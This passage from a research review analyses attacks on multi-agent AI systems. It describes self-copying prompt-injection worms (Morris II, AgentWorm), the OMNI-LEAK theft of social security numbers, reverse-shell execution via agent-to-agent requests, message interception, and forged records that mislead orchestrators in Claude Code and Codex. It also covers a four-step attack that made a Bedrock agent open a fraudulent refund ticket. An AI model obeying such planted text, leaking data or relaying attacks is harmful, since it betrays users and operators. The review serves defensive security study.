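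Three templates are far too few to establish that an agent is "not susceptible". *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later public competition in which 464 participants broke all 13 models, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

The texts also differed in whether they named the harmful act, which could explain much of the gap. The direct requests named it, as did the injection in the logged refusal. The false error only gave the system a reason to run a file that contained the harmful code. A model trained to refuse requests for a reverse shell can recognise one when it is named, but has almost nothing to recognise in the false error. Hijacking may therefore have done better because the attacker hid the purpose, rather than because the target was a multi-agent system.

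The false error probably also works partly because of its disguise. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Jeong and Xing, 2026) found that planted data imitating trusted metadata, such as tool responses or records of where something came from, misled standalone models as well as agents. A convincing false status report can therefore work without a second agent repeating it.

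Triedman and colleagues reasonably reply that a team makes an attack easier to hide, because no single agent has to see both the harmful code and the instruction to run it. A lone agent that opened the file would at least see the code. The logged refusal is a second reason to think that teams are different, because when a lone agent refuses, no other agent can take over the job.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one agent all of the team's tools and exposing it to the same false errors and hidden file. The experimenters would need to put equal effort into adapting attacks to the lone agent and to the team. If the team still ran the attacker's code much more often, the division of labour would be the cause. The Cornell Tech comparison changed the wording of the attack and the visibility of the harm at the same time, so it cannot show how much the division of labour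 contributed.

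## Experiments on attacks that travel between agents

An attacker's text can get past a sub-agent in two ways. The sub-agent may obey the text, which gives the attacker control of that agent and a way to reach the others. Or it may do its normal job and repeat the text in a report that a later agent acts on. Most of the experiments below involve a sub-agent that obeyed, so they can show how far the damage from one weak agent spreads. Only experiments in which the sub-agent relays the text without obeying it can show that resistant agents form a vulnerable system, because an agent that obeys is evidently not resistant.

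### Text that copies itself

In the earliest experiments, agents both followed the attacker's instructions and passed them on. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a worm for email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when drafting new ones. A poisoned email told the assistant to copy the email's text into its reply, which carried the text to the next person's assistant. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers called the worm "zero-click" because the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, although the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. They ran the experiment in a controlled setting,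 not on a public email system.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) applied the idea to agents within one system. They hid text in an email, PDF or web page, with instructions for each agent to drop its original job, do a new task suited to its role, and repeat the whole text to the next agent. The text also had a space where agents added the data they collected. In the data-theft version, a document reader passed the text to a database agent, which added private records, and a coding agent then wrote a program to send the records out. The attack counted as successful only if all three agents did their part.

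For comparison, Lee and Tiwari used a simpler text that asked the first agent to pass a single instruction to the second. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler text rarely got beyond two agents. The self-copying text spread further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history. With a shared history, copying mattered less, and in data theft with more than three agents the simpler text did about 8% better on average. Copying a long text exactly is an extra task that an agent can get wrong.

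The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4o copied the attack text more accurately and carried out the malicious tasks more reliably. Lee and Tiwari nevertheless describe GPT-4o as better at resisting, on the grounds that it ignored 66% of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. These percentages appear to be shares of the failed attacks, in which case they reflect why attacks failed, not how often.

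Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The text reached every agent after an average of 4.7 rounds in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. It included an instruction for the model that rated the agents' memories to give the text the top score. Without that instruction, the agents soon stopped recalling the text and the infection died out.

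Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a more recent worm on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people actually use. OpenClaw agents run continuously and meet other users' agents in shared chat channels. A hijacked agent writes the attack into its own configuration file, which it loads at every start, and then passes the attack on to the agents it meets. On an isolated network, 63% of 2,250 trials across five models succeeded, and the worm spread over as many as five hops. An infected agent could send persuasive follow-up messages if its target did not comply, so 63% is not the success rate of a single message.

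The chains of infection broke mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. Variants that shared a link or recommended a malicious add-on avoided this problem, since the full text stayed on a server.

### OMNI-LEAK

Naik and colleagues set their attack, OMNI-LEAK, in a more ordinary office system, with the orchestrator, database agent and notification agent described earlier. The attacker must be able to add text to the public table. A junior employee might have permission to add records, or a customer might submit a complaint that the company's software files automatically.

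Once a privileged user's question makes the database agent read the planted record, the social security numbers pass through the orchestrator to the notification agent, which emails them out. Access control did not stop the theft because it checks whether the current user may see the private table, and this user may. The attacker lacks that permission but never queries the system. Access control also does not check why the database agent reads the table or restrict where the numbers go afterwards.

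Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions. Nine of the texts used one of the three pretexts described earlier, and the tenth combined all three. In the explicit version, the attacker knew the database schema (the names and layout of its tables) and included the exact query for the private data. In the implicit version, the attacker did not know the schema and asked for the numbers in plain words. They tested these 20 texts with five harmless user questions and databases of three sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

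A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address, so sending them to the wrong address was a failure. The researchers then calculated the expected number of user queries per successful attack:

*E* = ⌈*N* / *s*⌉

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s* is the number of successes, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each figure in the table comes from 500 runs, and the three figures in a cell are for the small, medium and large databases.

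| Model used for all agents | Schema known | Schema hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, none, none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none |

At least one attack succeeded against every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but o4-mini was compromised in only one of 3,000 runs. Database size had no consistent effect. The paper reports both 9 and 13 for GPT-4.1-mini on the large database, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

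These averages understate the risk from an attacker who knows which text works best. Against GPT-4.1 with a hidden schema, the text that combined all the tactics needed 10, 17 and 10 queries at the three database sizes, compared with averages of 42, 34 and 56. Each of the lower figures comes from only 50 runs, but the advantage appears at all three sizes.

Naik and colleagues point out that a rate of one in 500 could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day and has access to the private table, and that every question makes the database agent read the planted record. The test questions were about departments, where the attacker had put the text, but a real company's questions would cover more topics. Even under these assumptions, the chance of at least one leak in 500 queries is about 63%, because *E* is an average.

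The attacks also disrupted the system's normal work. GPT-4.1 answered 92% to 100% of the harmless questions correctly without planted text, but only 62% to 78% with it. Some users would notice that something was wrong, but they probably wouldn't know what it was.

### How much a hidden schema helps

Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the schema adds little protection. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose figures barely changed on the two smaller databases. But for GPT-4.1, hiding the schema cut the success rate by about half on those databases and by two-thirds on the largest.

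The difference was much greater in a variant without the notification agent, where the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. Against a lone database agent running GPT-4.1, the attack took 10 to 12 queries per success when the attacker knew the schema and 167 to 250 when the attacker did not. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it took 10 to 15 queries per success with the schema and never succeeded without it. Hiding the schema therefore hinders attacks in some systems, but it is a poor defense to rely on.

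Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every email attack but was less reliable against the variant. When nearly the same text asked the database agent to copy the numbers to another table, about one attempt in ten succeeded if the attacker knew the schema. Naik and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to recognise phishing, so an unfamiliar email address alerted it to the attack. If so, its resistance depended more on recognising phishing than on recognising data theft in general.

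### Resistant agents in a team

In the same variant, Naik and colleagues tested the database agent both alone and under an orchestrator, with the same attack goal, a comparison missing from the Cornell Tech experiments. With GPT-4.1 and a hidden schema, each success took 167 to 250 queries when the agent was alone and 42 to 63 when it had an orchestrator. If each figure again rests on 500 runs, there were roughly 8 successes in 1,500 runs for the lone agent and 31 in 1,500 with the orchestrator, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

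These texts never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 when it ran alone. With an orchestrator, they succeeded about once in 78 runs on the small database and once in 450 to 500 on the others. Only the database agent could copy the data, so the orchestrator could have contributed only through its instructions. One possible explanation is laundering between the two agents, both copies of a resistant model. The database agent may have reported the planted demand without acting on it, and the orchestrator may then have sent it back as an order.

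Adding an orchestrator can make an attack more or less likely to succeed, depending on the model and the text. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less vulnerable to the same texts, and it made little difference to GPT-4.1 when the attacker knew the schema.

Mixing models had a larger effect, with a simpler cause. When GPT-4.1-mini ran the sub-agents under a Claude Sonnet 4 orchestrator, hidden-schema attacks needed only 6 to 9 queries, about the same as when GPT-4.1-mini ran everything. With the models reversed, these attacks never succeeded, and known-schema attacks succeeded only about 8 times in 1,500 runs. In the first arrangement, the paraphrasing described earlier kept the Claude orchestrator from recognising the attack, but GPT-4.1-mini had already followed the planted text. The result is good evidence for putting the most resistant model where untrusted content enters. It is poor evidence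 that resistant agents form a vulnerable team, because the sub-agents that let the attack in were not resistant.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) examined trust between agents more directly in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tested whether 18 models would run a malicious program in three situations. In the first, the user asked an agent with command-line access to run it. In the second, the agent looked up a document that contained the request in invisible text. In the third, one agent read the document and asked a second agent with command-line access to run the program.

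The reported shares of vulnerable models were 94.4% for user requests, 83.3% for documents and 100% for requests from another agent. A model counted as vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 attempts worked (six prompts with up to three runs each), so these percentages don't measure how often a typical attempt works. In the detailed results, attacks worked for about 74% of model-prompt pairs when the request came from the user, 58% when it came from a document and 81% when it came from another agent. On this measure, a request from another agent was only slightly more effective than one from the user.

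The more resistant models changed much more than the averages show. Llama 4 never ran the program when the request came from a user or a document, but ran it on four of the six prompts when the request came from another agent. Claude Sonnet 4 ran it on one prompt in each of the first two cases and on four in the third. Some models that had obeyed users on every prompt were slightly less compliant with other agents, so the evidence that models especially trust other agents comes mostly from those that had refused in the first two cases.

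Both the sender and the wording of the request changed. The prompts from users and documents surrounded the command with urgent demands, oddly spelled words or orders to ignore prior knowledge. The second agent received only the command, because the first agent had left out everything else. A model could have refused the longer prompt because it looked like an attack, and could have accepted the bare command from anyone. To separate the effect of the sender from that of the wording, the researchers would have had to send the bare command from a user as well.

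Under either explanation, the team has a problem, because one agent's ordinary summarising can remove the signs another would use to recognise an attack. Whether this shows that two resistant agents form a vulnerable team depends on which model forwarded the command, and the published results list only one model per test. If Llama 4 played both roles, it passed along a command that it would have refused to run.

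Splitting the work between agents prevented the attack in one case. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool that could only check a network connection, and hid the malicious command after the network address. When the text came from a user or document, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each passed the whole text to the tool, and the hidden command ran. When one agent forwarded the text to a second, the second agent extracted only the address. The attack worked again when the researchers used a tool with an official option for running other commands. An agent with a narrow job can therefore discard an attack, but only if its tool is narrow too.

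### When the attacker controls the messages

In other experiments, the attacker changes the messages agents send each other instead of planting a document. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker access to all messages going to one agent. A separate language model read these messages, judged how well its previous attempt had worked, and wrote new instructions for the victim. The attack aimed either to make the system refuse its task or to change the result, for example by adding to a program a function that would scan the user's file names.

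The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases for every combination of framework, task and team structure in the main tests, and usually in more than 70%. An attack counted as successful if the final output contained the attacker's change, whether or not anybody ran the program. Teams in which each agent passed its work to the next were generally the easiest to attack. Discussion among all the agents made attacks less successful when the change was easy to notice. For example, when the change was a wrong answer to a biology question, success on AutoGen fell from 93% to 44%. It rose to 95% when the attacker controlled the messages to the last of the three speakers instead of the second.

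MetaGPT and ChatDev both imitate software companies, but attacks succeeded more often against MetaGPT. MetaGPT, which passes work down a line of agents, produced the attacker's change in 76% to 100% of cases. ChatDev never did when the attacker controlled messages to its chief executive or product officer, although attacks through its technology officer or programmer succeeded 45% to 69% of the time. He and colleagues attribute the resistance to ChatDev's rules, which specify the goal and expected output of each phase.

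The attacker in these experiments has far more power than one who posts on a forum. They can read the agents' replies, adapt to them and replace messages repeatedly, whereas an attacker who plants a page gets only one fixed text into the system and has to rely on the agents to pass it on. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) also assumes an attacker with this much power, and trains a model to alter messages over several rounds without attracting attention.

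Such access is plausible when agents run on different servers and communicate over a poorly secured network. When they run inside one program, an attacker who can rewrite their messages probably controls part of the computer already. These success rates are best read as estimates of what could happen after a break-in and aren't comparable to the rates for web pages or database records.

These attacks also need different fixes. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, which would let the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone had changed it. Authentication would stop an interceptor on the network but not laundering, because FileSurfer would correctly sign its own report, including the attacker's false error. It also wouldn't stop self-copying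 attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that these attacks need no access to the channels because the compromised agent sends the messages itself.

### What the messages already contain

In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent had to fetch the private data at the attacker's request, but private data is often already in the messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agents needed only three. To schedule an appointment, for instance, an agent needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis.

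The researchers ran each task on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. Dividing the work reduced the share of runs with unneeded sensitive data in the final answer from 43.2% to 27.2%. However, in 68.8% of the two-agent runs, such data appeared in messages between the agents, which the user doesn't see.

In 41.7% of all runs, the internal messages or shared memory contained a violation but the final answer did not. Since 68.9% of runs had a violation somewhere, checking only final answers would miss about 60% of the runs with violations. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

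Claude 3.5 Sonnet overshared in internal messages in 28.1% of runs, and Mistral Large did so in 96.2%. All five models overshared more often in internal messages than in final answers.

El Yagoubi and colleagues call all of this leakage, but most of it is not a breach, because one agent sent another more data than the recipient needed and no outsider necessarily saw it. They recognise this distinction, but argue that the extra data still increases the damage if an attacker later compromises an agent or gets access to the logs.

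The paper also attributes too much of the oversharing to attacks. It reports rates of 28% to 35% for four frameworks without an attack, and attributes the overall rate of 68.8% to added hostile scenarios. Its own breakdown contradicts this, because agents overshared in internal messages in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. The reported attack success rate of 79.9% is unreliable because it counts any leak during an attack, including those that would have happened anyway. Agents appear to overshare normally, so an attacker who can redirect one message may get private data without persuading any agent to look for it.

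In a trial on 120 of the tasks, El Yagoubi and colleagues masked fields deemed unnecessary in messages and memory. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter removed data that some agents legitimately needed.

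## Tests of shipped products

Researchers built most of the systems tested so far from open-source parts. Commercial products add their own standing instructions, permission checks and filters, any of which could stop an attack that works in a laboratory. In November 2026, Keegan Wang and Anantika Mannby published tests of two such products, Claude Code and Codex, in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They ran both unmodified from the command line and used each product's own way of starting sub-agents.

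In the study, agents answered questions from a folder that contained forged records, and an attack succeeded if the system gave the false answer that the forgery supported. The attacker did not gain the use of any tool or receive any data. The results still matter for control-flow hijacking, because an orchestrator that accepts a sub-agent's false report about a record might also accept a false report about an error.

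### Forged records in Claude Code and Codex

All 180 questions were about invented stories, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. A question might ask which of two characters had designed an agreement, when the other had only surveyed a nearby road. The genuine record always stayed in the folder.

Wang and Mannby gave most of the forgeries two warning signs. A forged record was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the registration line that every genuine record had. The forgeries came in several types:

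- A correction stated that someone had amended the earlier record.
- An annotation, signed with a senior archivist's title, claimed that people had misread the record.
- In the repetition attack, several later sources repeated the false reading.
- The combined attack used all three methods, with five forged documents in a folder of 35 files.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The researchers compared three setups. The orchestrator searched the files itself, the weaker sub-agent searched them and reported back, or a sub-agent running the same model as the orchestrator did so. They counted a wrong answer as an error only if the system had answered correctly without the forgery. The table gives errors out of 180, and a dash marks a test they did not run.

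| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equal sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
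| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When Opus 5 read the files itself, it made one error with the annotation and one with the combined attack. When Haiku 4.5 read them instead, the errors rose to 20 (11%) and 75 (42%). In Codex, errors with the annotation rose from none to 44 (24%) when a sub-agent did the reading. These increases are too large to be due to chance. When the sub-agent was as strong as the main model, there was only one error across all three comparisons.

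Wang and Mannby also wrote a small reference harness whose internals they could inspect. In that harness, the repetition attack caused no errors in 540 trials when the orchestrator did the reading itself, 553 errors in 900 trials when a weaker sub-agent did it, and 11 in 540 when an equally strong sub-agent did. The same attack had no effect in Codex, so success against one harness is a poor guide to which forgery will work against another.

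### Where the orchestrator also failed

According to the paper's abstract, strong orchestrators made almost no errors in more than 1,000 trials when they searched the files themselves. That count, two errors in 1,080 trials, covers only the cells in which the orchestrator did well. Across all the published cells, orchestrators reading the files alone made 686 errors in 2,340 trials, or 29%.

About half of those errors came from corrections without warning signs, which Wang and Mannby included as a control. Nothing in such a document distinguishes it from a genuine correction, so a sensible reader might well accept it. Excluding the control trials, the orchestrators still made 331 errors in 1,980 trials (17%), mostly in Codex. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the ordinary correction in 172 of 180 trials, even though both warning signs were present.

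Wang and Mannby explain that delegation can only break a system where a careful reader would have caught the forgery. This explanation fits the results reasonably well, but it is narrower than the abstract suggests. One of the results missing from the abstract strengthens their case, because delegation added 97 errors with the ordinary correction in Claude Code, the largest increase in either product.

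The paper's title is also too strong, because the team was safer than its weakest agent, though much less safe than its orchestrator. In all three product tests with a figure for the weaker model alone, the team made fewer errors. With the annotation in Claude Code, the difference (20 errors against 22) could be chance, but with the combined attack the team made 75 errors and Haiku 4.5 alone made 136. Opus 5 evidently caught many of the errors even though it saw only Haiku's report.

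Testing the weaker model alone would not have identified most of the questions that the team later got wrong. Of the 20 errors with the annotation in Claude Code, 15 were on questions that Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly by itself. Some of this difference is random, since repeating a trial on the same question gave a different result 13% of the time.

### Weakness or delegation

Wang and Mannby tested whether delegation causes errors simply because a summary loses detail. They had weaker sub-agents search folders without forgeries, and neither product made any errors in 180 trials. Together with the near-zero results for equally strong sub-agents, this is good evidence that the errors depended mainly on how well the sub-agent handled forgeries.

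Results from the reference harness support the same conclusion. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the repetition attack caused 98 errors in 180 trials under Claude Opus 4.6 and 97 under Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the reader had a larger effect than changing the Claude model. Under Opus 4.6, errors rose to 118 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b.

Wang and Mannby report that weaker sub-agents make steadily more errors, but they do not measure weakness independently. The sub-agent that made the most errors, gpt-oss-20b, is newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and generally more capable. A model's general ability is therefore only a rough guide to how well it handles a suspicious document.

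The researchers also ran a simulation with 18 models and put the evidence into the prompt, so the models had no folder to search. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol adopted the claim in a forged document every time, compared with 26% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Llama 3.3 70B. When another agent merely asserted the false answer, the order largely reversed. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never adopted it, while Haiku 4.5 did so 28% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 13%. A developer therefore cannot use one ranking of models from weak to strong for every kind of message.

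Whether models adopted a false report also depended on how it arrived. They adopted the same report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a fellow agent. This is direct evidence for one part of laundering, since only the text's apparent role changed.

The main comparison is also weakened by a difference in tasks. An orchestrator that read the files itself had to choose between two named candidates, whereas a sub-agent was usually asked to summarise the files. Wang and Mannby designed a control that gave the sub-agent the original question, but they could run it only in the reference harness and do not report a separate rate for it.

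The researchers also made the orchestrator delegate. In Claude Code, they removed its file tools, so Opus 5 could not open the record even if the report made it suspicious. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate and then check each trial to see whether it had. In ordinary use, an orchestrator can normally read files itself. The error rates therefore apply to cases where it relies entirely on a sub-agent's report, and they don't measure how often that happens.

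### Lost warning signs

Claude Code exposes its sub-agents' messages, so the researchers could see what the orchestrator had received. In the combined attack, Opus 5 noticed the missing registration line in all 180 trials when it read the files itself, but Haiku 4.5 included a warning about the missing line in only 96 of its 180 reports.

The system gave the false answer in 54 of 84 trials (64%) when Haiku's report left out the warning, and still did in 21 of 96 (22%) when the report included it. Opus 5 had adopted the same claim in only 1 of 180 trials after reading the files, so it seems to have given less weight to a warning in a report than to one it found itself.

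The annotation results are less clear. Haiku 4.5 passed on the warning in 55 of 180 reports. The system made 4 errors in those 55 trials and 16 in the 125 trials without the warning, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also did not control which reports kept the warning, so the reports that left it out may have been worse in other ways, such as stating the false claim more confidently.

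Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegation removes the occasion to check a claim. In the combined attack, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using its tools when it searched the files and 3.2 when it delegated. The Claude Code trials cannot properly test this hypothesis because their setup also removed the orchestrator's direct means of checking.

The attack worked on other kinds of records. In an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrators made no errors in 59 trials when they read alone, while systems with a weaker reader made 32 errors in 60 trials. The attack did not work in a code repository, where the agents could check the claim with one text search. This limit matters for products that people use mainly for programming. Claims about who approved a change or why a team chose a design are harder to check against the code, so documents kept alongside a program may be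 more exposed than the program itself.

### Repeated errors and the effect of checking

In a separate simulation, an attacker agent tried to persuade a worker agent of a false answer. The worker then wrote a report for an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' reports into a final answer. The attacker fooled the worker in 757 of 780 trials, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of those. The results were similar for all five models that Wang and Mannby used as aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors.

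The aggregators could hardly have done better, because they saw neither the source nor the attacker's messages, and the report gave them no reason to doubt it. When the researchers supplied the original record, errors fell to zero in 780 trials, even though the attacker still fooled the workers. The 751 errors show that a strong model at the end of a chain can do little without evidence, but they provide almost no information about how gullible these models are.

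The researchers also tested verifiers, which check a claim before the system answers. In the simulation, a verifier that quoted the source prevented every error for all three models. A verifier that only asserted the correct answer worked about as well for two of the models but was less effective for GPT-4o-mini.

In a real harness, the system made 15 errors in 40 trials without a verifier. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and telling a verifier only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. There were too few trials to tell which of these two methods works better. An orchestrator told to read the record itself made no errors in 40 trials, but this loses part of the intended saving from delegation.

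The result is encouraging because a general warning is easy to add. But Wang and Mannby do not report how often a sceptical verifier rejected genuine corrections, which would be common in an archive or issue tracker. A verifier that distrusted every correction would pass this test but be of little use. The checks also depend on the correction having warning signs. When it had none, the orchestrators gave the wrong answer almost every time, even though they had the original record.

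### False records and planted instructions

Wang and Mannby also planted documents with explicit instructions for automated readers, the usual form of prompt injection. Every system they tested with these documents resisted the instructions. The forgeries that succeeded looked like records and contained no instructions.

The published hijacks left open whether a false report would work without a suggested action, and this study helps answer that. A document that contains no instruction can evidently mislead an orchestrator through a sub-agent's summary. The study did not test whether the orchestrator would then act on the false belief by running a file or sending data. An agent might be more cautious about a dangerous action than about answering a question, so these error rates are not estimates of how often a hijack would succeed.

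Other tests of the same products suggest that their resistance to planted instructions is far from complete. In October, *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reported that instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages worked in 7 of 30 cases on Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 5 of 30 on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Both models are older than the ones Wang and Mannby used as orchestrators. Claude Code had the lower attack rate but also completed fewer of the users' tasks (36.7%, compared with 70% for Codex).

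*IterInject* (2026) tested attacks on nine targets in Claude Code. Fixed attack texts fully succeeded against one target, while texts that the attacker's system repeatedly rewrote in response to feedback fully succeeded against five. The rewritten texts succeeded in all three attempts to leak information and in two of three attempts to cause an unwanted action, such as running a command. They did not fully succeed in any of the three attempts to make lasting changes to files. Wang and Mannby did not adapt their forgeries to each model, so the failures show only that the models resisted those particular texts, and a more persistent attacker might have done better.

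### Whether products use a weak reader by default

According to Wang and Mannby, each product uses a cheaper sub-agent by default. Claude Code's built-in file searcher, Explore, fit this description when Haiku 4.5 came out. Willison (2025) quoted Catherine Wu, then Claude Code's product manager, as saying in October 2025 that Haiku 4.5 now powered Explore while Sonnet 4.5 remained the main default.

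The default had changed before the study appeared. According to Anthropic, Explore has used the main conversation's model since version 2.1.198, instead of always using Haiku. The company's November 2026 documentation describes an exception for Fable, its more expensive model, whose users' searches may run on Opus. Sub-agents that users define also use the main agent's model unless someone specifies another. Someone therefore had to choose Haiku 4.5 as the reader for Opus 5.

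Users have good reason to choose Haiku for sub-agents. Anthropic lists lower cost as a benefit of sub-agents and names Haiku as a suitable model for saving money. Claude can also select a model itself when it starts a sub-agent. Any sub-agent that a Haiku sub-agent starts normally runs on Haiku too.

OpenAI's May documentation for Codex recommended a faster model for quick scans and reading, and Codex could choose one itself if the user had not specified a model. By September, according to OpenAI, a sub-agent used its parent's model unless a setting or an explicit request overrode it. Delegation is standard in both products, but the pairing that gave the worst results is an option their makers suggest for some work.

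### Strong and weak models in other harnesses

Cheap models are also common in harnesses that let users combine models from several companies. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested three released harnesses, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, and measured both harmful actions and bad advice. It used eight models as orchestrators, an expensive one and a cheaper one from each of four families.

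One of the orchestrator's four sub-agents had a hidden instruction that made it ignore a danger, pursue the attacker's goal or seek more control. The tasks involved threats such as malicious add-ons, web pages with planted instructions and poisoned memories. The orchestrator could not change any files itself, so damage could occur only if it delegated work to a sub-agent. This attacker is stronger than one who can only plant a document, because one sub-agent was already compromised when the task began.

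Cheaper orchestrators generally allowed more damage. In OpenCode, the harm score rose from 17.9 to 34.3 when GLM-4.7 replaced GLM-5.2, and from 17.6 to 31.3 when MiniMax-M2.5 replaced MiniMax-M3, but the two Kimi models differed by only one point. The earlier OMNI-LEAK results supported putting the most resistant model where untrusted content enters. However, once a sub-agent is compromised, the orchestrator becomes the main remaining defence, so having a resistant model read untrusted content does not justify using a cheaper orchestrator.

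Even strong orchestrators often followed risky advice after another sub-agent contradicted it. They did so in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations of model and harness. This rate is different from the share of tasks that ended in harm. When orchestrators could decide how many sub-agents to consult, no contradicting evidence appeared in 73.2% of tasks. In OpenCode, the two Kimi models followed contradicted advice most often but had the lowest harm scores.

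Requiring orchestrators to consult all four sub-agents reduced the share of tasks in which they accepted unsafe recommendations from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread through the system fell by only five percentage points. The timing of a correction mattered more. With all four consulted, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

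A harness could fail to deliver a warning to the orchestrator. An orchestrator saw a safer response in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20% of OpenClaw tasks, even though OpenClaw had started all the requested sub-agents. Requiring a check before acting improved most measures in OpenCode and Pi but worsened most in OpenClaw. Wang and Mannby's verifiers may therefore not repeat their good results in a harness that fails to deliver the evidence they need.

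Orchestrators also relied on labels when choosing which sub-agents to ask. They obtained the compromised sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when labels correctly identified which sub-agents belonged to their own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but in their worked examples the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for all of it. An attacker who can alter other metadata, such as a name or price tier, may also influence the control flow without writing any instructions.

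### Demonstrations on Google's and Amazon's platforms

Some tests run a demonstration application on a company's real platform. Trail of Bits did this in its pajaMAS demonstrations, released in July 2025. Google's kit supplied the tool for handing work from one agent to another, but Trail of Bits and its engineers decided which agents could call each other.

Most of the demonstrations had no dedicated safeguard. The exception was the model that checked web content but did not detect the instruction in the address. In another demonstration, the web-surfing agent had a tool whose name suggested that it made search results safe to read. The agent relied on the name and used the tool automatically, and the tool inserted the attacker's instructions whenever it encountered certain content. This attack requires getting a tool installed, which is harder than publishing a page.

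The demonstration in which the code agent created a page for the web agent relied on a loop, with each agent able to call the other. The page changed the web agent's saved preferences, so one request for a summary left the system open to code from any later page. The company recommends avoiding such loops, which a developer can find before running the system by diagramming which agents can call each other.

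*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, published by Unit 42 in April 2026, tested a sample application that Amazon provides for training developers on its Bedrock platform. A supervisor agent coordinated three others, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default instructions.

The attacker was a legitimate user of the chat window, so this was direct prompt injection and not an attack through outside content. Unit 42 proceeded in four steps:

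1. They sent a message whose answer revealed whether every request went through the supervisor or whether a router sent simple ones straight to a specialist.
2. They asked for a general account of what the specialists could do. The supervisor had instructions not to disclose its agents or tools, but it described their jobs in enough detail to identify them.
3. They worded a request so that it would reach a chosen specialist, and told the supervisor to pass it on without changing it.
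4. They had the specialist reveal its instructions or its tools, or use a tool for them.

In the most serious example, the solar-panel agent opened a support ticket asking for a refund and free credits for the attacker. Its log recorded a call to the ticket tool with the attacker's text. The tool was meant only for solar-panel problems that the agent could not solve, but the supervisor relayed the request and the solar-panel agent carried it out.

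Unit 42's researchers had switched off both of Bedrock's relevant safeguards, the filter for prompt attacks and an early step that screens users' requests. When they turned on the filter, it stopped all the attacks, and they found no flaw in Bedrock itself. The test shows what can happen when a developer leaves these protections off. It is weak evidence of the filter's strength, because Unit 42 gives no success rates and does not describe any attempt to rewrite the attacks to get past the filter. The attacks also came in messages from a user, so the test does not show how well the filter would handle an instruction in a web page or another agent's report.

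### Hijacks of coding products

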